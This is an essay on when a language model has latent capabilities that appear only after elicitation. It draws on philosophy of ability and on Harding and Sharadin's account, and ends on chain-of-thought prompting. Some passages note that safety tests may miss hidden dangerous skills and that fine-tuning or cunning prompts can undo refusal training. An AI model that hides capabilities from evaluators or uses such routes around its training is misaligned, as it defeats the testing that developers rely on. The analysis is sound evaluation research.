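# Whether a Model Has Capabilities That Appear Only After Elicitation

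## Having an ability, exercising it, and being able to acquire it

A large language model is a program that continues text, and how well it does a task depends much on how people use it. Suppose someone gives a model a word problem that takes five steps of arithmetic and tells it to reply with only a number. The model gets the answer wrong. The person then gives the same model the same problem but tells it to write out its working first, and it gets the answer right. The model did not change between the two runs. Did it already have the ability to solve the problem before the second one?

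Most people would probably say yes, since the new instruction contained no arithmetic. They would hesitate if the model had been given a calculator for the second run, or a day of extra training on similar problems. Researchers call all of this elicitation, meaning any deliberate attempt to get a model to perform a task as well as it can, by prompting, tools, surrounding software or a limited amount of training. They call an ability a latent capability when they think the model had it all along but ordinary use failed to show it. Whether they are right matters in safety testing, because a developer who sees a model fail a test for some dangerous skill would like to conclude that the model lacks the skill, but a better prompt may later show that it doesn't.

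Philosophers have long studied what it is to have an ability, and several of their distinctions fit this case closely. These distinctions are easier to apply if one knows roughly how a model is made.

### How a language model is made and run

A neural network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, a developer runs the network over an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the weights until it predicts well which piece of text comes next. The result is a base model, which only continues documents. If a user types in a question, the model may produce an answer or more questions, because many documents are lists of questions. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights again using examples of good answers, people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the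 training procedure strengthens whatever led to a high score. The weights normally stay fixed after post-training.

From its weights and the user's text (the prompt), a model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. A sampling procedure picks one piece, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text, and then the computation repeats. Because of the randomness, the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on another. Many products add a scaffold, which is software that writes the prompts, keeps notes, calls the model repeatedly and passes its output to tools such as a web browser. A model together with its scaffold and tools is a system. Any test result therefore applies to particular weights under a particular prompt, sampling method, scaffold, set of tools and time limit. Two tests of the same named model can differ in these conditions.

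People often use "base model" in a way that confuses two questions. The first is what the pretrained weights can do before any post-training, which people ask to find out whether post-training added an ability or only brought one out. The second is what a fixed set of weights can do without a scaffold, however those weights were trained. In that case, the possible sources of added ability are software and tools. People will call a chat model "the base model" when they compare it with the same weights inside a scaffold, even if it has just had months of reinforcement learning. An experiment can answer one question without answering the other. If a web browser accounts for a model's gain on a test, that result doesn't show what pretraining put into the weights.

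### Having a power without using it

A thing can have a power without exercising it. A glass is fragile while it sits whole on the shelf, and a person whose arm hangs at her side can raise it. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle reports that the Megarians, a rival school, denied this. He thought their view absurd, because it implies that a builder loses the art of building when he puts down his tools and somehow regains it when he picks them up again. Later philosophers have mostly sided with Aristotle. If the same is true of models, a failed test never shows by itself that the ability is missing.

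It is less obvious whether a model has abilities in the philosophers' sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, substantially revised 2025) classifies an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. Mere objects have dispositions, such as fragility, but no abilities. The power to speak French is an ability because speaking is an action, but the power to understand French is not an ability. A reader who doubts that language models are agents can replace "ability" with "disposition" in most of what follows with little loss, since dispositions also exist when nothing brings them out, and telling a hidden one from an absent one poses the same problem.

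Aristotle drew a finer distinction in *De Anima* II.5. We may call someone a knower of grammar because she is human and humans can learn grammar. We may also call her a knower because she has learnt it, even if she is now asleep or thinking about something else, or because she is at this moment recognising a particular letter as an A. In the first two cases she knows grammar only potentially, but in different senses. Someone who hasn't learnt grammar must be changed through instruction from one state into its opposite, while someone who has learnt it only has to wake up, if she is asleep, and turn her mind to it, provided nothing gets in the way. Aristotle compares these to the two senses in which we might say that a boy and a grown man can be a general.

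Applied to models, the scheme turns the opening question into whether an intervention lets a model use an ability it already has, like waking the grammarian, or gives it a new one, like sending someone to school. The kind of intervention is a poor guide to the answer. An instruction to write out the working looks like waking and a week of training looks like schooling, but a prompt can run to hundreds of pages and include a textbook, so that much of the schooling happens inside the prompt. Training can be slight, and may only stop a model from giving up early on problems it could already finish. The answer depends on the model's state before the intervention, and an observer sees only what the model does before and after.

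### Which circumstances count

Philosophers who follow Tony Honoré and Alfred Mele distinguish between general and specific abilities. A trained tennis player has the general ability to serve even when she is miles from a court and has no ball. She also has the specific ability when she is in a position to serve now, such as when she is standing at the service line with a racquet and ball. In these terms, the model that must answer with only a number lacks the specific ability to solve the problem, and the dispute is over whether it has the general one.

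General abilities also differ in the range of conditions under which an agent can exercise them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Simon Kittle, calls abilities global if the range is wide and local if it is narrow. A player who can serve only on a well-kept court, with hardly any wind and no distractions, still has a general ability to serve, but a local one. Many elicited successes look local in this sense, because the model solves the problem under one wording of the prompt and fails under paraphrases. "It has the ability" and "it has the ability only under that wording" are then both true, so people who argue over them may not disagree about the model.

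Kadri Vihvelin draws a different distinction, between narrow and wide abilities. An agent's narrow abilities depend only on her internal make-up, so exact duplicates under the same laws of nature share all of them. Her wide abilities also depend on her surroundings. No person has a perfect duplicate, but models are routinely copied. If the weights are a model's whole make-up, two copies have the same narrow abilities, even when one succeeds with a better prompt at a task the other fails without it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the fine-tuned model is no longer a duplicate of the original, but this doesn't show that it has gained a new ability. A splint on a finger and ten years of lessons both change a pianist's body, but only the lessons give her the ability to play.

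Schwarz (2020) argues in *Ability and possibility* that a statement with "can" means that an act is compatible with certain facts, and that the conversation determines which facts. For example, "Charley can play the piano" may be true even if he is on an Arctic expedition with no piano in reach. If he has a broken arm, the sentence may be true or false, depending on whether we mean his lasting skill or his present state. It may even be true if he has never had a lesson. If Charley has a disability and we are considering which instruments it would allow him to take up, the sentence means that he could learn the piano. These readings differ in whether we hold facts such as the broken arm or the missing lessons fixed or let them vary.

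"The model can do it" is loose in the same way. One speaker holds the prompt fixed, another holds only the weights fixed, and a third lets the weights vary as long as the extra training takes few resources. Some philosophers object to the idea that an agent's abilities could depend on the interests of whoever is talking about them, and they have a point. The speaker's interests determine which fact is under discussion, but not whether it holds. Once people agree on what to hold fixed, whether the model can do the task doesn't depend on how they word the question.

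### Hidden powers and powers not yet gained

A thing can have a power that circumstances stop it from showing. The standard example is a crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam packaging. The glass is still disposed to break when struck, but the packaging masks that disposition by keeping it whole. A variant is the finked glass, which would turn to steel just before the blow landed. Both cases raise a problem for the simple idea that a fragile thing is one that would break if struck, and a similar problem for the idea that an agent can do whatever she would do if she tried.

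An instruction to reply with only a number is like packing around a fragile glass. The packing keeps the glass from breaking, and the instruction keeps the model from writing out intermediate results that could lead it to the answer. But this comparison presupposes that the model already had the ability, which is what it is meant to establish. We know that a packed glass is fragile because we have seen unpacked glasses break and know something about the structure of the material. With a model, success after the intervention is often the only evidence that the ability was already there. That evidence is good if the intervention only removed an obstacle, but much weaker if it added something the model lacked.

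Philosophers also dispute what remains of an ability when something masks it. Randolph Clarke, arguing against those who treat abilities as dispositions, grants that a person may keep her competence unimpaired even when something would stop her from exercising it. But if neither the obstacle nor its presence is up to her, he argues, she is in an ordinary sense unable to act. A masked competence is therefore not necessarily available. A model whose developer has trained it to refuse a class of requests may keep the competence, though an ordinary user cannot access it. Someone who holds the weights and can retrain the model may be able to.

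The other possibility is that there was no ability to mask, only the means of acquiring one. Barbara Vetter would call this an iterated potentiality, which is a potentiality to have a further potentiality. She uses "potentiality" for both the dispositions of objects and the abilities of agents, and Vetter (2018) includes iterated potentialities among the features that her account of possibility needs. In *Vetter on Varieties of Potentiality*, written for a reading group, Pickup (2016) calls the next potentiality in the series the immediate manifestation, and what the series finally leads to the ultimate manifestation. Before the first lesson, Charley has a potentiality whose immediate manifestation is the ability to play and whose ultimate manifestation is playing. Charley is then like Aristotle's unschooled human being, but an iterated potentiality can have more steps. For example, Charley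 might first have to acquire the patience to take lessons.

Iterated potentialities, such as the potential to acquire an ability, are easy to have. An untrained neural network with random weights has the potential to acquire every ability that training will ever give it. Nobody calls these latent capabilities, because the term would then apply to every ability a model could learn. Saying that a model could acquire an ability is useful only with some measure of how far the model is from having it. Vetter's potentialities come in degrees, which allows for such a measure but does not supply one. For models, the natural candidates are the amount of training needed and the amount of information the training has to convey.

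### The person in front of the safe

A harder case lies between a hidden ability and a missing one. Maisy stands before a safe and doesn't know its combination, which is 448-961-5237. Schwarz, who credits the example to Erik Carlson, thinks we would naturally say that she can't open the safe. Yet she can dial any number she likes, including 448-961-5237, and dialling that number is all it takes to open the safe. Similarly, Cyril has never learnt the digits of π. He can say "three, one, four" and the rest in any order, but we still deny that he can recite the first ten digits.

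Schwarz answers that the sentence has two readings. Maisy can open the safe "effectively", because she could decide to dial that number and doing so would open it. She cannot open it "transparently", which is a stronger reading because it also requires knowing which decision would open the safe. Similarly, Charley can play the Moonlight Sonata but doesn't know that it is Eddie's favourite piece, so he can play Eddie's favourite piece only in the effective sense. Saying that he can do so is still informative, because few people can play the sonata, whereas nearly everyone can turn a dial.

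The strong reading matters because it is connected to what people ought to do. If opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, an adviser who knows the number could sensibly tell Maisy to dial 448-961-5237. Telling her to open the safe would be useless, and nobody would blame her for leaving it shut. Schwarz does not require people to know that they have an ability. In his example, Dotty is in a room with one door, which she wrongly believes is locked. She can leave just by deciding to, because if she learnt that she could leave, she would know how. If the room instead had three doors, with only one unlocked and an alarm that locked it as soon as she tried another, Dotty could get out only by luck.

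Other accounts allow that Maisy can open the safe, or make the answer depend on a further question. In posthumously published work, David Lewis proposed roughly that a person can do something if there is a basic action that would amount to doing it and no obstacle to that basic action. Dialling the number would amount to opening the safe, and nothing obstructs her fingers, so she can open it unless ignorance is an obstacle. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, hold that someone can do a thing if there is a practically available action that, if she tries it, results in her doing the thing. The answer then depends on whether dialling that particular number is practically available to a person who has no reason to pick it out from the rest. Neither account has a settled theory of its key term, obstacles in Lewis's case and availability in the other, and such a theory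 is needed to decide whether Maisy can open the safe.

Writers on social power face the same problem, because power often depends on knowing what to do. Alvin Goldman's *Toward a theory of social power* (1972) connects power with getting what one wants. On that approach, ignorance counts against power, since Maisy wants the safe open and it stays shut. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh 2025) gives a similar test of power: whether the outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. But Abizadeh drops the condition, kept by Goldman and many other theorists, that power must work through the agent's own actions. His example is a mafia godfather whose henchmen anticipate his wishes and carry them out without a word from him. Such a man could get the safe opened without knowing the combination, as long as someone else knew how to open it. The test handles luck less well.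 If Maisy's first guess would happen to be 448-961-5237, the safe would open if she wanted it to, but one would still hesitate to say that she had power over it.

In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert says an agent has power over an outcome to the extent that she can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. He lists knowledge among the resources of power, alongside money, status and weapons, which puts Maisy, in her ignorance, in much the same position as someone who lacks the fare for a train. Peter Morriss separates ability, which is what a person could do given suitable conditions, from "ableness", which is what she can do in the conditions she is actually in. Dowding calls the distinction important for measuring what people are capable of. It fits Charley in the Arctic, who has the ability but lacks the ableness. It is harder to apply to Maisy, who has the safe in front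 of her. She lacks ableness, but whether she has the ability depends on whether the missing information belongs to her circumstances or to her, and the distinction doesn't settle that.

Asking whether Maisy knows how to open the safe doesn't settle whether she is able to, because a person can know how to do something without being able to do it. A retired ski instructor whose knees no longer let him ski may still know how to ski and be able to teach it. Maisy is in the opposite position, since she is physically able to open the safe but doesn't know how. Boylan responds that statements about know-how depend on context, and are sometimes about what he calls a person's indicative abilities and sometimes about her subjunctive ones.

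The weak reading is almost useless for language models. Sampling from a model can in principle produce almost any string of text, so in the effective sense almost any model can write a correct proof of any theorem that has one, just as Cyril can utter the digits of π. People who say a model can do mathematics must mean something stronger, at least that it gets right answers for a reason and with some regularity. Anthony Kenny's hopeless darts player, who hits the bull once in a lifetime, does not have the ability to hit it, and a model that gets one right answer in ten thousand random samples arguably lacks the ability too.

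The resources of the people using a model complicate this distinction. A safe with a ten-digit combination has ten billion possibilities, and at one a second Maisy would need more than three hundred years to try them all. With a machine that tries a million a second, she would need less than three hours, and it would be odd to insist that she can't open the safe. Similarly, someone who can sample a model thousands of times and quickly recognise a correct answer can get the result, whether or not the model could be said to have the ability by itself.

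### Three verdicts on an elicited success

When a model fails at a task and then succeeds after someone intervenes, one possible explanation is that it already had the ability but the ability was hidden. Suppose Maisy learnt the combination to a safe years ago and has forgotten that she ever did. A friend mentions the holiday on which she first used the safe, and she remembers the number and dials it. The friend's remark would not have helped a stranger. It is reasonable to call an ability hidden if what the intervention supplies is useless to anyone who doesn't already have the rest of what the task requires.

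Another verdict is that the model had only the potential to acquire the ability, and the intervention realised it. Maisy likewise acquires the ability to open the safe if she takes a course in safe-cracking, or if somebody reads her the number and she memorises it. The number's ten digits amount to about 33 bits of information and take a few seconds to say, yet they are all she was missing. An intervention that is small and takes little effort may therefore be a reminder or the entire lesson, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

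The ability may also belong to a larger whole. Vetter uses the term "joint potentialities" for those that several things have together. The examples Pickup lists include two musicians who can play a duet that neither can play alone, and a particular key and door. On this account, the key has an extrinsic potentiality to open that door, but only because the key and door have one jointly. A model that gets its sums right with a calculator attached can be described in the same way. It is not false to say that the model can do the sums, as long as nobody then expects it to do them without the calculator. If people will use the combined system, its abilities may be the ones worth measuring.

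We can roughly check which verdict is right for a person by taking the help away and seeing what they can still do. Maisy still knows a combination that she remembered or memorised, but not one that she was reading off a card. The check also works for fine-tuning, whose effects stay in the weights, but not for prompts. Fixed weights keep nothing from one run to the next, so the model that solved the problem with its working written out will go wrong again when the old instruction returns, whether the ability was its own or came from the prompt.

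## Whether a model would succeed if it tried

Removing a prompt doesn't show whether the prompt supplied the ability, so we need a definition of having a capability that settles which successes count and under which prompts. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose one in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They build on the old idea that a person can do something if she would do it when she tried. They don't claim that language models are agents. They say a model "can" do something in the same way that people say a particle detector can detect the Higgs boson, without supposing that it wants to.

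Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, a tester shows him vases and compares his verdicts with the records. Each vase is a query, and agreement with the records is the success condition. The lighting and whether he may pick the vases up are background conditions. If the capability is adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as 23 and 34, and success is giving the correct sum. The tester has to turn each pair into a text prompt. Her rule for doing so, which Harding and Sharadin call a prompting strategy, is a background condition, as is the sampling method.

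### What practitioners seem to mean

One right answer is weak evidence that a model has a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each next piece of text at random from its vocabulary, with equal probability. UNIFORM could produce anything that a language model produces, yet it has almost no capabilities. So a capability requires reliable success over a range of queries.

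Failure is weak evidence that a person lacks an ability, because they may be distracted or the room may be dark. Cognitive scientists, following Noam Chomsky, call the underlying ability "competence" and its expression on a given occasion "performance". Harding and Sharadin think that a new prompt or sampling method changes a model's performance but not its competence.

Together, these two points give a simple definition: a model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does X. Harding and Sharadin believe that most practitioners use this definition, and they call it the orthodox analysis, after a similar view of "can" in linguistics. Mandelkern and colleagues object that the linguistic version requires only that an act be compatible with the facts, which implies that even a child who hardly ever hits the dartboard can hit the bullseye. Requiring reliability excludes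 the child and Kenny's darts player. It also excludes UNIFORM, unless it has an extraordinary run of luck.

Reliable success can still come about in the wrong way. Kevin may have seen every vase before, with its label. Or he may be sorting the vases by how battered they are, in a collection where the battered ones happen to be the forgeries. Both happen with models. McCoy and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, an early language model that scored highly on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples built to make those rules fail. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

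Harding and Sharadin's toy case is the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model replies 57, which is correct but is no evidence that it can add. In a second version, the tester asks for a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the question, and the model happens to pick 57. Neither prompt satisfies the orthodox definition, since both would fail on most other sums. But a tester could write the correct total into the prompt for every pair of numbers, and the model would be right every time.

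### Testing for trying

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their definition, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across queries whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at doing X. As shorthand, they say that the model "tries", and they attach no importance to whether it deserves the word. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, a 2025 framework for testers, uses the same shorthand to define a capability as something a system would reliably succeed at if it tried.

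The word "reliably" lets Harding and Sharadin's definition avoid one standard objection to the older idea. If a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, it is false that she would have holed it if she had tried, yet she surely had the ability. Romy Jaster's view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, avoids the same objection by counting successes, so that an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. Harding and Sharadin's definition is close to Jaster's, but it replaces the intention with a fact about how to explain the output.

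They also give a behavioural test for trying. The output must change when the tester changes something in the input that is relevant to X, but not when she changes something irrelevant.

A tester asks a model "What is 23 + 34?" and it answers 57. She then changes 23 to 24, and if the model is adding, its answer becomes 58. Next she restores the original numbers and asks for "the sum of 23 and 34", and the answer should still be 57. The model passes if it gives the expected answer both times.

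When the prompt begins with "Whatever I ask, output 57", changing 23 to 24 in the question leaves the answer at 57, so the model fails the first condition. If the tester then replaces the 57 in the instruction with 61, the answer changes to 61, which confirms that the model is taking its answer from the instruction.

The random-number prompt should fail the second condition, because writing "plus" for "+" sets off a new draw. But there are eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60, so a model that draws evenly will repeat its 57 one time in eleven. Because it will pass both conditions together about 8% of the time, the test needs more than one rewording.

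Trying doesn't require success. A model that answers 56 to the first sum and 57 to the second, however the tester words them, counts as trying to add and failing. This makes the test more delicate than it looks. Consider a model that multiplies. It answers 782, moves to 816 when 23 becomes 24, and sticks to 782 under rewording, so it passes both conditions for adding. Harding and Sharadin's reply is that the tester must look for changes on which the two explanations come apart. Asking for 22 + 35 is one, since the sum is still 57 while the product drops to 770. (Here the numbers change and an adding model's answer does not, so a "relevant" change has to mean one that alters the right answer.)

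A model whose sums are always one too low is harder to deal with. It may be adding badly, or it may be correctly computing one less than the sum, and the second explanation predicts its outputs better. But if every regular error may count as success at some neighbouring task, a model never tries and fails, and Harding and Sharadin offer only the general idea of a best explanation to prevent this. The ambiguity will mislead nobody in arithmetic, but when a model gives consistently poor answers about chemistry, the verdict on its capability depends on whether the tester counts them as failed attempts or as attempts at something else.

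Harding and Sharadin concede that the test may not work for translation, because almost any change to a sentence alters what a translator should write, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. They also concede that no behavioural test can distinguish two capabilities that always lead to the same outputs. They recommend examining the computation inside the model in such cases.

### The evaluation procedure

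The definition leads to a procedure for testers:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. Run every query under each set.
4. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, and throw away the outputs that fail it.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under at least one set, it has the capability. If there is no such set, it lacks it.

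Step 4 can change a result dramatically. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 questions and gets 90 of the other 100 right. It would score 9% on an ordinary benchmark and 90% under this procedure. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on the second figure when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. Their warning is justified because the 100 questions the model attempted may have been the easy ones.

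Steps 2 and 5 don't quite match, because the tester tries only several sets of background conditions, while the definition depends on whether any set works. A success can therefore show that such a set exists, but a failure shows only that these prompts and settings didn't work.

The procedure also affects how to compare two models. Harding and Sharadin would give each model the conditions in which it does best, so long as it is trying in them. HELM, a large suite of benchmarks, gives every model the same prompt. They think this confuses performance with competence, because the same prompt can hamper one model and suit another.

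### What prompts and training change

Ignoring answers that are right by accident, a model's score is the share of questions on which it tries multiplied by its success rate when it tries. Interventions can change either factor. A few-shot prompt, which puts some solved examples before the question, works partly by getting the model to try the intended task rather than another. A model that tries on 40% of questions and succeeds in 90% of those attempts scores 36%. If examples get it to try on 95% of questions and its success rate stays the same, the score rises to about 86%, though the model has become no better at the task. According to Harding and Sharadin, telling a model to reason step by step instead raises its success rate on questions where it was already trying.

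Training on human preferences mostly affects whether a model tries to do something. After such training, a model produces hate speech far less often. Harding and Sharadin think it still could, because this stage makes few updates compared with earlier training, penalises large departures from the original model's outputs, and can be overcome by later fine-tuning or cunning prompts. The prompts are the best evidence of the four, since they show that the same weights produce hate speech under some background conditions. The 2026 paper *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* argues for measuring a system's propensities, or what it is inclined to do, separately from its capabilities. Harding and Sharadin likewise want evaluators to report how often a model tries where that matters for its use.

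Fine-tuning needs separate treatment because it changes the weights. Harding and Sharadin hold that it produces a different model, since tuning an old model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights differ only in degree. On this view, a success after fine-tuning is the new model's success. They soften this in footnote 38, where they say that if a model learns to do X with very little computation, compared for example with its original training, that is indirect evidence that the original could already do X. They add that the amount of computation needed might measure how hard the capability is to elicit.

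Their definition of "the original could already do X" is that some prompt and sampling method would make the original weights succeed reliably when the model tries. A small amount of fine-tuning doesn't produce such a prompt, so they have to infer that one exists. They reason that the training was too slight to build the skill, so it probably got the model to try, and a suitable prompt would have done the same. This is a sensible guess when the model refuses or misunderstands the answer format.

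The footnote's guess is unreliable when the model lacks only a little information. Maisy needed only ten digits to open her safe, and a brief training run could teach those digits to a model that had never seen them. That wouldn't mean the original model knew the combination. The amount of compute used in training doesn't measure how much information the model gained, so other researchers have tried to measure that information directly. Comparing fine-tuning with pretraining makes the problem worse. If a developer uses ten times as much compute for pretraining, the same fine-tuning run becomes a tenth as large relative to pretraining, but it teaches the model just as much. The guess is safest when the fine-tuned model solves problems quite unlike its training examples, because the examples can't have supplied the answers.

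### Where the model ends

All this assumes a boundary between the model and its background conditions. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the mathematical function that its weights and architecture define. They treat everything else as background, even the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces the model reads. Mirchandani and colleagues (2023) raised scores on a set of abstract puzzles by changing how the text was cut up, which supports treating the tokenizer as background even though a model trains with one particular tokenizer.

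The general rule behind this, which they call the fixed-point perspective, is that a feature belongs to the model to the extent that it stays fixed across all evaluations of the model. They regard the choice of what to count as part of the model as largely a convention, to be settled by what is useful for evaluation. A customer who always uses a chatbot behind the same content filter could reasonably count the filter as part of the system, but the company's engineers, who switch it on and off, could not. If the filter is perfect, the customer's system cannot produce the harmful output, although the model inside it keeps the general ability to do so, which the filter masks.

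Harding and Sharadin also conclude that very complex scaffolding amounts to a change in the architecture and so creates a new model. This doesn't seem to follow, because the rule depends on what stays fixed between evaluations, not on complexity. If testers run the same weights with and without an elaborate scaffold, the rule treats the scaffold as background. The rule also conflicts with their view that each new set of weights is a new model. If safety testers routinely fine-tuned every model a little, the weights would vary between evaluations, and the rule would treat them as background too.

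### A model that can never try

Keith Lehrer raised an objection to defining ability by trying, and Roderick Chisholm made a similar one. Lehrer imagines that someone offers him a bowl of red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they remind him of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't choose to, so he is unable to touch them.

The corresponding model is one whose preference training worked perfectly, so that no prompt gets it to try to produce hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin admit that one would want to say the training had removed the ability, but they also doubt whether that conditional is definitely true or false when trying means so little. Their procedure doesn't help here, because step 4 would leave no outputs to assess.

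They suggest repairing the account by borrowing Mandelkern and colleagues' requirement that a suitable action be practically available. Taking a sugar ball is not available to Lehrer's man, so he can't take one. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that availability is itself a notion of ability, so the account leaves part of ability unexplained. Harding and Sharadin answer that, for language models, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. That likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that would count as performing the action. The perfectly trained model gives hate speech no probability, so on this account it lacks the ability to produce it.

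Real models seldom give any text a probability of exactly zero, so the repair needs a cut-off. The repair deals with Lehrer's case, but it also drops the part of the original account that dealt with ignorance, which is a worse problem. For Mandelkern and colleagues, an action normally counts as available only if the person knows that it is a way of getting the result or of avoiding it, so dialling the right number isn't available to Maisy at her safe. The repair has no such requirement. A model that guesses on a test with four options gives the right letter a probability of 25%, which isn't negligible, and it is correct whenever it writes that letter. If one may pick a different action for each question, the repaired definition counts a pure guesser as able to pass the test. Harding and Sharadin mention the repair only as something available "if required" and don't work it out.

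### Prompts that carry the solution

The definition requires success in *some* background conditions, and a prompting strategy can be any rule for turning queries into text, including one that puts the correct total in the prompt. Harding and Sharadin reply that a model that repeats a number from its prompt isn't trying to add, so the condition about trying excludes this case.

Their behavioural test rules out a model that copies the total from the prompt only if the tester changes that total and leaves the question alone. Suppose the prompt reads "The total is 57. What is 23 + 34?" If she changes the pair to 24 and 34 and lets the rule write a new prompt, the prompt will give the total as 58. The copying model will answer 58, as an adding model would, and rewording the question won't change its answer, so it passes. If she instead changes only the total, to 61, the copying model will answer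 61 and an adding model will answer 57.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, builds a similar change into its definitions. It distinguishes a model's success at a task in three cases: when the prompt omits the results of earlier tasks that the task depends on, when it gives them correctly, and when it gives false ones. Comparing the third case with the first shows whether false results make the model do worse than it would with none.

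Changing the numbers will not reveal whether a prompt has supplied the method rather than the answer. If the prompt explains how to add the units, carry the ten and add the tens, a model that follows the instructions will answer correctly whatever the numbers are. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, that model can add, and a model that reliably follows written instructions can do anything for which someone can write adequate instructions. This definition is reasonable for assessing what a person with a good manual could get the model to do, but it is much too generous for assessing what the model learned in training.

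*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a stricter definition: a capability is present if average performance over a range of prompts stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. If a model succeeds 95% of the time under one prompt and 5% of the time under nine others, Harding and Sharadin would use the 95% figure, while this definition would use the average, 14%. The same paper calls a capability latent if it can be elicited by prompting or by "steering", which means altering the model's internal activity as it runs, and absent if the model needs explicit training. This puts a capability that needs ten minutes of fine-tuning in the same class as one that needs a year, a problem footnote 38 is meant to avoid. The average also depends on who chooses the prompts.

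### Competence that no prompt brings out

Harding and Sharadin look for competence in what a model does under its best conditions, whereas Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define it as the system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions. They define performance as how closely behaviour meets that standard. They object that researchers readily explain away a model's good scores, as they would those of a student who cheated, but rarely consider that bad scores may understate its competence, as they might for a student who panicked.

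An experiment by Hu and Frank (2024) compared two ways of testing a model's grammar. One is to show the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask for the number of the better sentence. The other is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences, without asking it anything. The second method often gives better results, because stating a judgement about grammar is a further task beyond keeping track of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about base models and false-belief tests, which examine whether someone can follow what another person wrongly believes. A model that can't reply in the required format may still give the right completion a higher probability.

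Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way, as the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples may have taught the models something, but so may the training the people received.

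It isn't always clear which of a task's demands are extra to the ability being tested. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave models letter puzzles based on a shuffled alphabet, found that their scores fell, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf's criterion is whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that produce its successes or from other parts, which can't be determined from scores alone.

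Most of these cases fit Harding and Sharadin's account, since some change to the conditions makes the model succeed. The two accounts disagree about what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic interference. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network formed a general procedure for the task while it still held memorised answers from its training examples, and these disturbed its output on new sums until further training removed them. For Millière and Rathkopf, the network was competent even before they were removed. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, it probably could not yet do the sums, because no way of presenting them made it reliable, and deleting the memorised answers changes the weights and so makes a different model. They do allow a tester to count internal states as success, but that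 would show that the network had a procedure for adding, not that it could give the answers. Millière and Rathkopf's account is closer to the question of whether an ability was already in the weights, but applying it requires analysing the network's internal workings, which is much easier for a toy network than for a large commercial model.

The accounts also differ over whether memorising answers counts as an ability. Millière and Rathkopf deny that a model with a giant table of memorised sums is competent at addition, because it couldn't handle new ones. Harding and Sharadin say that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say he could detect forgeries. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could memorise all their sums, and no sum in that range would be new to it. Asking for sums of three-digit numbers, which the table doesn't cover, would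 show the difference between recalling sums and calculating them.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that most of the capabilities people want to test are theoretical properties that no benchmark measures directly, so inferring a capability from scores requires a theory that connects them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* takes one such theory from psychological testing. In this theory, a capability is a level that, together with a task's difficulty, predicts how likely the system is to succeed. Testers estimate it by plotting success against difficulty. A model that adds by a general but imperfect method should do gradually worse as the numbers get longer, while one with a complete two-digit table should add numbers of up to two digits perfectly and fail on longer ones. If the prompt contains the answers, the curve should be nearly flat, because a problem's difficulty doesn't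 affect how hard its answer is to copy.

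## Prompting a model to reason step by step

The best-known example of a latent capability dates from 2022, when two groups of researchers greatly improved existing language models' answers to arithmetic word problems by changing only the prompts.

### Worked examples and a single sentence

Few-shot prompts for word problems had usually consisted of example questions with only their final answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight examples that also included a few sentences of reasoning before the answer, called a chain of thought, and put them before each test question. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only final answers, but when they included the reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

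The effect was large on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems that take several steps. Prompting PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to reason step by step raised its score from 17.9% to 56.9%. An earlier team had reached 55% by fine-tuning GPT-3 on such problems and adding a second model to check its answers.

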